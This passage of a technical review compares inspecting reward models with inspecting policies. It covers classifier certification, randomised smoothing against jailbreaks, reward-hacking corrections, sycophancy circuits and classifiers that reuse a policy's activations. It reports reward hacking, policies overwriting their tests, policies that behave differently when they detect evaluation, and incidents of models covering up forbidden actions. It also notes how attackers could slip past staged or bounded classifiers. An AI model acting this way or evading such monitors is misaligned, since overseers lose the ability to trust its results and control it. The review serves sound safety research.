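| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
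| Harmful test texts caught (%) | 86 | 85 | 100 |
| Boxes certified | None | None | None |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 texts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Share of fitted distribution above the threshold (%) | 55 | 90 | 80 |

The single boxes could not have passed because each contains all 10,000 texts, including some that the classifier already scored below the threshold. Running the classifier on those texts would have revealed the same errors. The smaller boxes can leave some texts out, so their failure is less predictable. A more informative test would set aside the texts that the classifier misses and try to certify a box around the rest.

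The last row of the table gives a weaker kind of guarantee. The team fitted Gaussian distributions to the hidden states and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. These figures are lower than the share of real texts the classifiers caught, probably because the fitted distributions describe the hidden states poorly. Llama's figure is 80%, although it caught all 100 harmful test texts, and BERT's is 55%, although it caught 86%. Lowering BERT's threshold to 0.13 raises its figure to 100% but reduces its precision on the test texts from 93% to 63%.

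### Which texts a certified box would cover

Even a successful proof would apply only to texts whose hidden states fall inside the box. To see how many do, Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 harmful texts and tested them on 100 others from the same dataset. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the new harmful texts, along with many harmless ones. Llama's contained only 23%, and using several boxes raised this to at most 28%.

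The team concludes that Llama spreads harmful content over a wider region, but its larger number of dimensions could explain much of the difference. A text falls outside the box if it exceeds the limits in even one direction. With 9,900 texts setting the limits, a new text has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of exceeding them in any given direction. If the directions vary independently, a box with 768 dimensions, as in the smallest GPT-2, should contain about 86% of new texts, and a box with Llama's 4,096 dimensions about 44%.

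An attacker would also try wordings whose hidden states fall outside the box. The proof covers only the final layer, so it sets no limit on how far a rewording can move the hidden state.

The box also contains points that no text produces. Its worst corner combines the least favourable value of every entry, and there may be no text with that combination. A failed certificate therefore doesn't show that a harmful text can get through, and Kezins and colleagues can't turn the failing point back into words to check. A successful certificate would still be valid, since it would cover every text in the box.

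### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about inputs instead of hidden states. The developer runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and averages the results. A slightly altered input produces mostly the same noisy copies, so the average can't change much.

Researchers first developed the method for images, where they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. If the classifier is right on a share p of the noisy copies, its majority verdict can't change for any alteration smaller than

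σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of an alteration is the ordinary distance between the two lists of pixel values. At p = 0.98, the limit is about 2.05σ. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, and a person would give the same label to all the images within a small enough distance.

Words don't lie on a continuous scale, so there is no text halfway between "bread" and "bomb". *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that Gaussian noise isn't well defined for tokens. *CluCERT* (2025) instead masks some words at random and replaces them with similar ones, which requires deciding which words count as similar.

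Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, measure the size of a change by the number of tokens replaced. One of their methods masks each token with probability β. If someone replaces d tokens, the chance that the masks hide all of them is β^d, and in that case the copy is the same as one made from the original. Even if the detector fails on every other copy, its average score g satisfies

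g(altered text) ≥ g(original text) − (1 − β^d)

Suppose a harmful request has an average score of 0.98 and the threshold is 0.5. With β = 0.9, the guarantee holds for six replaced tokens, since 0.98 − 0.47 = 0.51, but not for seven. With β = 0.5, it fails after a single replacement. A useful guarantee therefore requires a high β, which means the detector must recognise a harmful request from about a tenth of its tokens. Such a detector would have to rely heavily on individual words, the shortcut that causes false alarms on harmless requests.

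In their experiments, Chen and colleagues replaced tokens with random ones instead of masks, which gives a guarantee at least as strong for the same average score. The guarantee for a detector based on GPT-4o covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the request. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, it covered an average of 6.41, but only for replacements within a block added at the end.

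An ordinary paraphrase replaces far more than two tokens. Changing a few tokens can also reverse a request's meaning, in which case the verdict should change. Chen and colleagues point out that adding 20 tokens is enough to make a harmful request harmless. Each guarantee also covers only edits to a particular request that the detector already flags, not a harmful request written from scratch.

### A certificate for the reward head

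Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea of a certified distance to reward models, but they vary the reward head instead of the text. In the kind of reinforcement learning they use, the policy writes several answers to each prompt. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward r is above the group's average r̄, and less likely if it is below. The smallest change to the reward head that would move an answer to the other side of the average has length

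Δ = |r − r̄| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h̄ is the group's average hidden state. Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above average, and their hidden states lie at distances of 1 and 5 from h̄. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1, so a much smaller error in the reward head could have put the second answer above average by mistake.

The method multiplies each answer's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ. With ε = 0.2, the factors are 0.6 and −1, so training now discourages the second answer. In a summarisation task, a gold reward model scored a 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries above human-written ones 60% of the time with this correction and 21% without it. The method had the best result in five of six settings, though its lead was small with some of the larger policies. The team used the same gold model to choose every method's settings, so all the results may be somewhat optimistic. With a very weak KL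 penalty, quality collapsed with or without the correction.

A large Δ doesn't mean the reward is right. Since r − r̄ equals w · (h − h̄), Δ is the length of w multiplied by the absolute value of the cosine between w and h − h̄. It is largest when an answer's hidden state differs from the average only in the direction of the reward head w. A hack that moves the hidden state in that direction would get the highest possible certificate, and the method would reduce its influence on training the least.

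## Whether inspecting the judge is cheaper than inspecting the policy

Comparing inspection of a reward model with inspection of a policy involves computation, labour, and the consequences of finding a fault late. Inspecting the reward model takes less computation if it is the smaller network, but this saving mostly disappears when the two networks are the same size. Repairs also take fewer resources if someone finds the fault before reinforcement learning starts. However, some of a policy's faults don't come from its reward model.

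### Computation

Nadaf gives approximate running times for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on one A100, a GPU for data centres:

- reading the preference layer by layer: 5 seconds per pair of answers
- component attribution: 10 seconds per pair
- all the ready-made bias probes: 5 minutes
- patching all 64 components: 30 minutes per pair
- training a sparse autoencoder on one layer: 8 to 24 hours

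For the 695 or so RewardBench pairs in Nadaf's experiments, that comes to about an hour for the layer readings, two hours for attribution and two weeks for patching. Much of the patching time probably comes from the software. Patching 64 components in thirty minutes works out to 28 seconds each, but each patch needs only one more run on one text, and the layer reading runs the model on two texts in 5 seconds. At that speed, patching a pair should take about three minutes.

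Nadaf did not time the same tools on a policy. This table gives a rough comparison using invented workloads. A transformer is assumed to perform two operations per parameter for each token it processes, or six when it also updates its weights. Each text has 600 tokens, including the prompt, and 8B means 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 8B judge scores 1,000 pairs of answers | 1.2 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ |
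| 8B policy writes 1,000 answers | 0.6 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 70B policy writes 1,000 answers | 0.6 million | 8.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 8B policy writes 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, 8B judge picks the best | 7.7 million for each model | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Reinforcement learning with an 8B policy and an 8B judge, 8 answers to each of 100,000 prompts | 480 million for each model | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Testing the judge takes less than a quarter as much computation as testing the 70B policy, but twice as much as testing the 8B policy. Testing a policy also requires grading its answers, and if another 8B model does that, the total for the 8B policy is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, the same as for the judge. The saving therefore comes from using a smaller network, not from scoring text in itself. Counting operations makes the policy look slightly more efficient than it is, because a GPU works less efficiently when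 it writes one token at a time than when it reads a whole text at once.

Testing a judge also takes fewer examples than testing a policy. In the earlier test for a confident tone, the average score difference was 0.4, with a standard deviation of 1.0. About 50 pairs would detect an effect of that size four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. If training on this reward raised a policy's rate of overconfident answers from 10% to 15%, detecting that rise with the same reliability would take about 700 graded answers from before training and 700 from after. The test on pairs is much quicker to run, though it measures the judge's preference for a confident tone and not the effect of that preference on the policy.

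A judge is also simpler to inspect because it has only one score to explain. With a policy, the inspector must choose which tokens of the answer to explain and which alternative to compare each one with.

### Labour and late discovery

Staff time may well cost more than GPU time, but studies seldom report it. The test sets give some idea of the work involved. RewardHackBench needed two attorneys and three law students, and Bharadwaj and colleagues collected 1,500 human judgements to compare reward models with people on five attributes. Once the answer pairs in a test set are labelled, an inspector can run every new reward model on them without new labels. A policy writes different answers each time, so they have to be graded again, either by people or by a language model with its own biases.

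This advantage applies to testing known biases. Naming the features of a sparse autoencoder, or reading rewritten answers to see what else the rewriter changed, probably takes as long for a judge as for a policy.

The largest potential saving comes from timing. Let p be the chance that a reward model has a fault serious enough to make developers repeat reinforcement learning, q the chance that a test finds it, and R the cost of the repeat. A test that costs C pays for itself on average if

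C < p · q · R

With p = 20%, q = 50% and the training run from the table, the right-hand side is 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, 200 times the number needed to score 1,000 pairs. If p is 1%, the right-hand side is still ten times that number. Computation is therefore a poor reason to skip a paired test before training. Even the best-of-64 test, which shows what a policy's answers look like under optimization pressure from the reward, takes less than 1% of the run's computation.

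R may be smaller than this in practice, because developers can return to a saved checkpoint instead of starting again. The formula also leaves out false alarms. Wang and colleagues doubt that a policy would ever learn some of the biases they found, and the experiment with length penalties showed that a correction can make a policy less accurate. A developer who corrects every bias a test finds could end up with a worse policy than one who ran no test.

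### The case for starting with the judge

An inspector can give a judge any text, including text a policy would rarely write. Suppose a policy invents a court case in one answer out of 10,000. An inspector would need to read about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one invented case. The inspector could instead write such an answer by hand and have the judge score it, which takes minutes, and the score shows whether training would encourage the behaviour.

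A policy may also behave differently when it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In some cases, the policy's activations indicated that it had detected the evaluation, although its answers didn't mention it. If such a policy behaves better when it detects a test, its test results will be too optimistic. A reward model is trained only to agree with the labels, so it has no obvious reason to score a text differently when an inspector submits it.

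One judge can also help train many policies. In the table's example, testing the 8B judge takes as much compute as having two 8B policies write their test answers, so testing the judge takes less once there are three policies. The same applies to checkpoints of one policy, because the policy changes throughout a training run and a test of it soon goes out of date, while a reward model usually stays fixed.

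*BiasReducer* provides some evidence that repairs to a judge carry over to policies trained on it. The two policies trained on the edited reward model were less wordy than those trained on the original.

Nadaf also proposes tests that run while the reward model itself is being trained. A program would score a fixed set of pairs every so many steps and raise an alarm if, say, the model began to reward a flaw that it had previously penalised. The library also includes a "distortion index", which takes a list of qualities and a set of test probes and estimates how poorly the probes cover each quality. According to the theory behind it, policies will sacrifice the qualities that nobody measures. To check this, Nadaf suggests leaving one quality out of the evaluation, training a policy, and seeing whether that quality is the one that gets worse. Nadaf has not run this experiment, but if it worked,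 an inspector could predict a policy's faults before the policy was trained.

### Reward and what the policy learns

Inspectors can use what they find in the judge to make predictions about the policy, but those predictions can fail. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the policy doesn't receive its score as input. Instead, the algorithm uses the score to strengthen whatever computation produced a highly rated answer. Several computations can produce the same answer, and the judge's scores don't determine which of them training will strengthen.

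In the pesticide example, a reward model that prefers the answer with symptoms and doses could teach a policy to be informative, to write lists, or to emphasise danger. These habits produce similar answers to questions about poisons, but very different answers to a request for advice about a nervous child's first day at school. An inspector could understand the reward model perfectly and still not know which habit the policy had learned.

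For the same reason, training on a reward doesn't automatically give a policy the goal of getting a high score. A policy that learned to write lists would keep writing them even where lists scored badly, until further training changed it. Whether reinforcement learning can also produce policies that pursue the reward itself is disputed. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments that would settle it, and cites an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Language models complicate this because they have read about rewards and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins, so it can strengthen reasoning about how to score well from the start.

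However this dispute is resolved, two policies could give identical answers in training, one because it had learned to help and the other because it had learned to score well. An inspector could tell them apart only by examining the policies themselves.

### Biases from before the reward

Some biases are present in a policy before any reward model has influenced it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why language models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B." They used multiple-choice questions and four kinds of hint, including a fake earlier answer and an irrelevant fact about the wrong option.

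In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, researchers replaced the outputs of the eight attention heads that mattered most with those from the same question without the hint. This restored 69% to 92% of the correct answers that the hints had overturned, on questions mostly not used to choose the heads. Replacing the outputs of random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. To test whether later training had built this mechanism, the researchers copied some of the heads' weights from the pretrained model into the finished chat model. The chat model followed hints about as often as before, so those weights don't explain any difference in hint-following between the two models.

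Pretrained models also follow hints when the prompt is plain text without chat markers. Most of the pretrained models tested can barely answer the questions in the chat format, which makes it look as if later training created the hint-following. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, with no hints in them, raised its rate of following hints in chat to that of a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples.

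Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints of two public model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, from before and after a final round of reinforcement learning. Hints had more influence afterwards in 12 of 13 comparisons. They also ran each checkpoint in the smallest pair of each family with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For hints like "I think the answer is B", this moved the hints' influence 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, so the change lies largely in where those layers attend.

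This final round used verifiable rewards, meaning that a program checked the answers, so there was no learned reward model to inspect. The program presumably did not reward agreeing with users, so reading it would have given no warning.

The evidence has limits. The same heads play only a modest part in sycophancy outside multiple choice. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu model showed no change, but its weights had also barely moved. The training recipe clearly matters, because Meta's own chat model is less influenced by hints than Tulu-3, though both are built on the same Llama base. A reward model can still add to an existing sycophantic tendency, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* argues, so an inspector who examines only the reward model would mistake what it added for all of the policy's sycophancy.

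Inspecting a judge may incidentally reveal such a tendency if the judge and the policy come from the same base model, since reward models inherit some preferences from pretraining. Even this evidence is unavailable when the base models differ.

### When there is no reward model to open

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 show that a developer can finish training without a learned reward model. If a program gives the reward, inspecting the judge means reading code, which takes little effort. But loopholes in tests often become obvious only after a policy has found them. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the policies could overwrite the tests, a fault that activations from a judge could not have revealed.

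Other developers have a language model grade answers against a written rubric. Anyone can read the rubric, but the grade may depend mostly on how the model applies it, as with Sodhi and colleagues' later rubrics. Paired tests work on such a grader as they do on a reward model, though they take more compute if the grader writes out its reasoning.

Outsiders face a more basic obstacle because, as Nadaf points out, they can't use any tool that needs weights on the reward models in leading companies' training pipelines. Academic researchers can study Skywork or ArmoRM in detail, but those models didn't train the commercial chatbots most people use. Outsiders can at least send prompts to a commercial policy and read its answers. If a developer has published the weights from before and after training, they can also use the log-ratio formula that Christian and colleagues used to roughly estimate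 the reward that would explain the change.

### Explaining a policy directly

Inspecting a policy from the inside has become more practical, though it still takes a lot of compute. The natural language autoencoder, a method from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, uses two more language models that start as copies of the policy. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt vector match the original as closely as possible, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

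The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, but in the team's tests they became more informative over training. On a benchmark where automated agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than those with other tools. Some succeeded without access to the model's training data, which matters to auditors who can't see a policy's reward model or data.

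Inspecting a larger policy takes more computation. Describing one activation in 100 tokens takes about 100 times as much computation as the policy used to process the token the activation came from, not counting the computation needed to train two extra models. An inspector would normally describe only a few selected positions. By comparison, projecting onto a reward head takes a few thousand multiplications.

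Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its work towards such practical tools. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand a neural network's mechanisms fully, and now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult to reach, but translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in its production monitors, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

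Two of Lindsey's reasons for the change favour inspecting the policy. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents, such as attacks by its models on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was representing when it acted. A reward model might help explain how a tendency to act this way arose, but it contains no record of the incident.

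The tools may still miss the most serious faults. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. That doubt applies to judges too, but it matters less for them, only because an inspector can learn so much of what they want to know about a judge from its scores.

### Safety classifiers that reuse the policy

Safety classifiers that read the policy's activations, like the Gemini probes, make it harder to separate inspecting the judge from inspecting the policy. Developers use them to save the computation that a separate classifier would need. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the system by about 25%.

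In this 2025 study, a team at Anthropic built a classifier by retraining a copy of the policy's last layer. The copy reuses the computation from the policy's earlier layers and leaves the policy unchanged. The team trained it on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They tested it on disguised versions of dangerous questions, prompts that had succeeded against another system, and harmless prompts. The retrained layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that adds 25% to the computation. Anthropic keeps the policy's size secret, so the team gives only an illustrative figure for the computation its method adds, about 4%. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement.

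Linear probes were cheaper still, at perhaps 0.1%. The best ones performed between separate classifiers that add 2% and 9%. One of these probes scores each token and keeps a moving average,

m_t = 0.5 · s_t + 0.5 · m_(t−1)

where s_t is the score of token t. The prompt's final score is the highest value that m reaches. Five harmful tokens in a prompt of 1,000 have a weight of only 0.5% in an ordinary average, but if each scores 1, the moving average rises to 0.97. A probe that used the ordinary average did worse than the smallest separate classifier.

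A classifier that uses little compute can also select which prompts go to a larger one. If the first stage uses compute c₁, the second uses c₂, and a share f of harmless prompts reaches the second stage, the average compute per harmless prompt is c₁ + f · c₂. If the first stage is a probe that uses 0.1% of the policy's compute, the second is as large as the policy, and f = 5%, the average is 5.1% of the policy's compute, compared with 100% if the second stage checked every prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that such combinations reduce compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. But an attacker who gets past the weaker first stage avoids the second.

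The team did not test these classifiers against people trying to defeat them, and warns that a classifier built into the model under attack could be easier to fool. The team also studied only prompts.

Results from one policy may not hold for another. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) measures how far a prompt's hidden state points in a harmful direction at each layer. A very small network then classifies the prompt by how this measurement changes across layers, for instance how steadily it rises and at which layer it first becomes high. The method stores 262 kilobytes, while a separate 7-billion-parameter guard takes up about 14 gigabytes.

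| F1 on | Lowest of four policies | Highest of four policies | Best separate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 92.1 | 98.4 | 96.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.4 | 73.1 | 81.5 |
| ToxicChat | 62.7 | 74.6 | 78.9 |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 84.7 | 89.3 | 87.8 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt write that their method beats every guard on jailbreaks with all four policies, but their figures show this only for OLMo2-7B. That is also the only policy with which the method has a higher average than the best guard. On OpenAI's moderation data, the method trails by 8 points or more, not the 2 to 4 points they mention.

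Training such a classifier needs little labelled data. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, used 500 labelled prompts to train each probe and 100 more to choose the layer, with policies of up to 3 billion parameters. F1 was above 0.90 for finance, law and regulation, but only in the low to mid 0.70s for toxic language. They trained a separate probe for each domain and tested it on data from the same collection. This tends to hide any shortcuts the probe has learned, so the labour saved on training may have to go into building harder tests.

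When the policy and the classifier share a network, one sparse autoencoder trained on the shared layers can be used to inspect both. But each policy update changes the activations that the classifier reads, so developers have to retrain and retest the classifier, whereas updating the policy doesn't change a separate guard.

### Which to inspect first

If a policy already shows a fault, comparing training stages can indicate whether the judge is worth inspecting. The inspector measures how often the fault occurs before and after reinforcement learning, then uses the reward model to score matched answers with and without it. If the fault became more common and the answers containing it score higher, the reward model is the likely source. If it became more common but the scores are about the same, the fault may accompany something else that the model rewards, such as length. If the fault was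 just as common before reinforcement learning, the inspector should look at the pretrained model and the fine-tuning examples.

In other situations, the timing and the available access usually decide where to begin:

| Situation | Inspect first | First step |
|---|---|---|
| New reward model, policy not yet trained | Reward model | Score matched pairs, then read the best of 64 answers |
| One reward model for several policies | Reward model | Build a set of pairs to reuse on every new version |
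| Reward from a program | Program and policy | Read the code, then look for loopholes in high-scoring answers from a short training run |
| Language model grading with a rubric | Rubric and grader | Test the grader on pairs that the rubric leaves undecided |
| Commercial policy, secret reward model | Policy | Compare answers to prompts that differ in one detail |
| Harmful act by a policy in use | Policy | Examine the activations from the moment it acted |
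| Separate safety classifier | Classifier | Test on a held-out dataset and on same-topic pairs |
| Classifier built on the policy's activations | Both together | Attack the combined system, and repeat after every update |
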